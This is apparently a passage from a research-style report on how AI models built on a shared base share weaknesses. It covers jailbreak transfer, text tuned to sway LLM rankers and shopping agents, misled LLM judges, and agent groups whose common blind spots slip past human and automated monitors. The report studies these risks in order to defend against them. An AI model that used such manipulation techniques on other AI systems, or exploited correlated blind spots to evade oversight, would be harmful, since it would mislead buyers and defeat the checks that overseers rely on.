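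The separate base models in this experiment differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, so models from different companies might disagree more. The reward models that shared a base had also all learned from the same preference data, so models that different companies fine-tune from one base might share fewer preferences. Some flaws earned high scores from every reward model. For example, assistants trained against the whole group still overused formulaic answers.

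Models built on the same base also have more similar weaknesses than models built on different bases, though the latter still share many. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 small models on requests designed to get around their safety training. The success rates of different requests had an average correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same base, 0.811 between models whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The models that shared a base had also received the same safety training, with only the order of examples changed, so the result may not hold for models that separate companies adapt.

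Studies of commercial ranking mostly test strangers, and influence often carries over between them:

- *GEO-Bench* (2026) compared 15 ways of promoting a product and found that they ranked in nearly the same order of effectiveness on different language models, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. The size of the gains varied.
- *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) found that text tuned to GPT-4o kept part of its effect on Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.
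- *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) tuned text to Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other models. Compared with its position on Llama 3.1, the promoted item ranked an average of 0.12 places lower on Mistral 7B, 0.55 lower on DeepSeek 7B and 0.05 higher on Vicuna 7B.

Vicuna descends from an older Llama model, so the last result may reflect an advantage among related models. But Mistral, an unrelated model, was only 0.17 places behind, and one related model is not enough to establish a pattern.

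Even closely related models can respond differently to the same content. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) found that web text that influenced Claude Sonnet also strongly influenced Claude Haiku, while text that influenced Haiku had much less effect on Sonnet. Haiku, the smaller model, may simply have been easier to influence. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred products in the bottom row of a page, while the official release preferred those in the top row, so a seller who had learned the preview's preference would have had to start again.

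A second model can also correct a judge that has been misled. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading cue to each question, such as a claim that experts favored a particular answer. One model answered, and a second read its reasoning before giving the final answer. Accuracy under appeals to authority was 74.0% when Qwen2.5-72B checked a smaller model from its own family, and 82.8% when GPT-4o checked Qwen2.5-72B. The pairing with GPT-4o also did better on two of the other three kinds of bias.

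This comparison mixes the effect of the models being related with differences in their abilities, and the two arrangements started with different judges. Using an unrelated model also didn't always help. Under appeals to authority, Kimi K2.5 was 82.0% accurate when it answered alone but only 50.0% when it first read Qwen's reasoning, which is below the 66.5% that Qwen2.5-72B reached without any check.

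None of these studies compares how much the same text sways judges or buying agents that different teams fine-tuned from one base with how much it sways models built on other bases. To test this, researchers could take several bases of similar ability and fine-tune each one on each of several datasets. They would write many descriptions of each product, all stating the same facts, and pick those that one model favored most. They would then measure how much these descriptions changed the choices of every other model, and repeat the process using each model in turn to pick the descriptions.

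If $T_{ij}$ is the change in model $j$'s choices when the descriptions come from model $i$'s favorites, the researchers could fit

$$T_{ij} = \mu + s_i + v_j + \rho\,[\text{same base}] + \tau\,[\text{same fine-tuning data}] + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here, $\mu$ is the average change, $s_i$ accounts for descriptions that persuade models in general, and $v_j$ accounts for models that are easy to sway. The extra influence among models is $\rho$ for those with a common base and $\tau$ for those with common fine-tuning data, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Using descriptions of equal merit would test for a shared taste. Repeating the test with a clearly worse product would show whether the influence was strong enough to count as a shared weakness.

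### How many systems share a base

Concentration depends on how many decisions rely on each base. If base $b$ handles a share $s_b$ of decisions, the chance that two decisions picked at random rely on the same base is

$$C = \sum_b s_b^2$$

If four bases handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of decisions, $C$ is 0.30. The market is then about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equally popular bases ($1/C$).

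The available evidence is not enough to calculate this figure for deployed systems. All ten reward models that Christian and colleagues studied were built on Llama or Gemma, but they focused on those two bases because both were common on one leaderboard. Reward models are also a small, specialized part of the market. Hugging Face describes Qwen as one of the largest foundations of open development, which suggests concentration but doesn't measure how much people use the resulting models.

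Measuring how concentrated use is among base models would require usage figures and disclosure of each product's base. Counting the models derived from each base is not enough, because one popular product may handle more decisions than thousands of experimental copies. Market shares by company are also unreliable, because a company may sell models built on several bases, as Alibaba does with the different sizes of Qwen3, and different companies may build on the same base. Some companies don't disclose the base they use. Cursor, for example, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5.

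### Groups of agents that fail together

A common base creates a risk when organizations use several AI agents to check one another. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organization Gradient Institute, calls this risk "monoculture collapse". If the agents share a blind spot, one misleading input can make them all fail at once. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, and neither a human supervisor nor an automated monitor detects a problem.

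Suppose three agents review documents and each wrongly approves 10% of the flawed ones. If their common base determines the verdict half the time and they err independently otherwise, all three approve about 5% of the flawed documents, compared with 0.1% for fully independent agents. Requiring all three to approve therefore lets through about half as many flawed documents as a single review would.

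Gradient Institute recommends varying the models, training methods and prompts, and adding checks by people or fixed rules. It also suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign. Other studies have measured correlated errors, so the concern that models will fail together is well founded for mistakes they make on their own. It is less certain how often outsiders could deliberately cause such failures, because experiments on whether influence transfers between models seldom test whole groups of agents.

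Companies adapt a common base with their own data, instructions and tools, which may give their agents different preferences. The experiments with metaphors and reward models support this only when the new training is extensive enough. Instructions also have uneven effects. In the shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues, telling a model to prioritize price reduced the influence of the platform's "Overall Pick" label, but telling it to ignore a product's position did little. *The Bias is in the Details* found that more detailed prompts improved resistance to bias by up to 14.9% in most cases. Different instructions help little when agents all read the same misleading web page. Tools might help more if they give agents different evidence, such as a price history or a database record.

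Another reply is that using different developers' models doesn't remove the problem, since those models also share weaknesses. This makes a common base less important as a cause, but it extends the risk beyond models that share one. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen and GPT models behaved about as similarly as sibling models do, although their measure used only five prompts. Gradient Institute itself says that systems built on different models can form a monoculture.

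Defenders of a common base can also point out that it is easier to test and repair. Results from Chang and colleagues partly support this, since a test of one model predicted its close relatives' weaknesses much better than it predicted the weaknesses of models from another training run. An organization that uses ten bases may therefore need ten sets of tests. The advantage of a common base shrinks as companies fine-tune their copies in different ways.

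Some defenses work across models that don't share a base. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) used the experience of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to build defenses against manipulated search results, then tested each defense on all five. Manipulation succeeded an average of 6.2% of the time when a model used the defense built from its own experience and 7.2% when it used another model's. In one case the borrowed defense worked better, with manipulation of Claude succeeding 4.1% of the time under DeepSeek V4-Pro's defense and 5.5% under Claude's own.

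A repair to a shared base model also may not reach every system built on it. A company that runs its own copy of an open model has to install the corrected version and repeat its fine-tuning, or find another way to apply the fix. Until it does, anyone can study the old weights and look for text that sways the copies in use.
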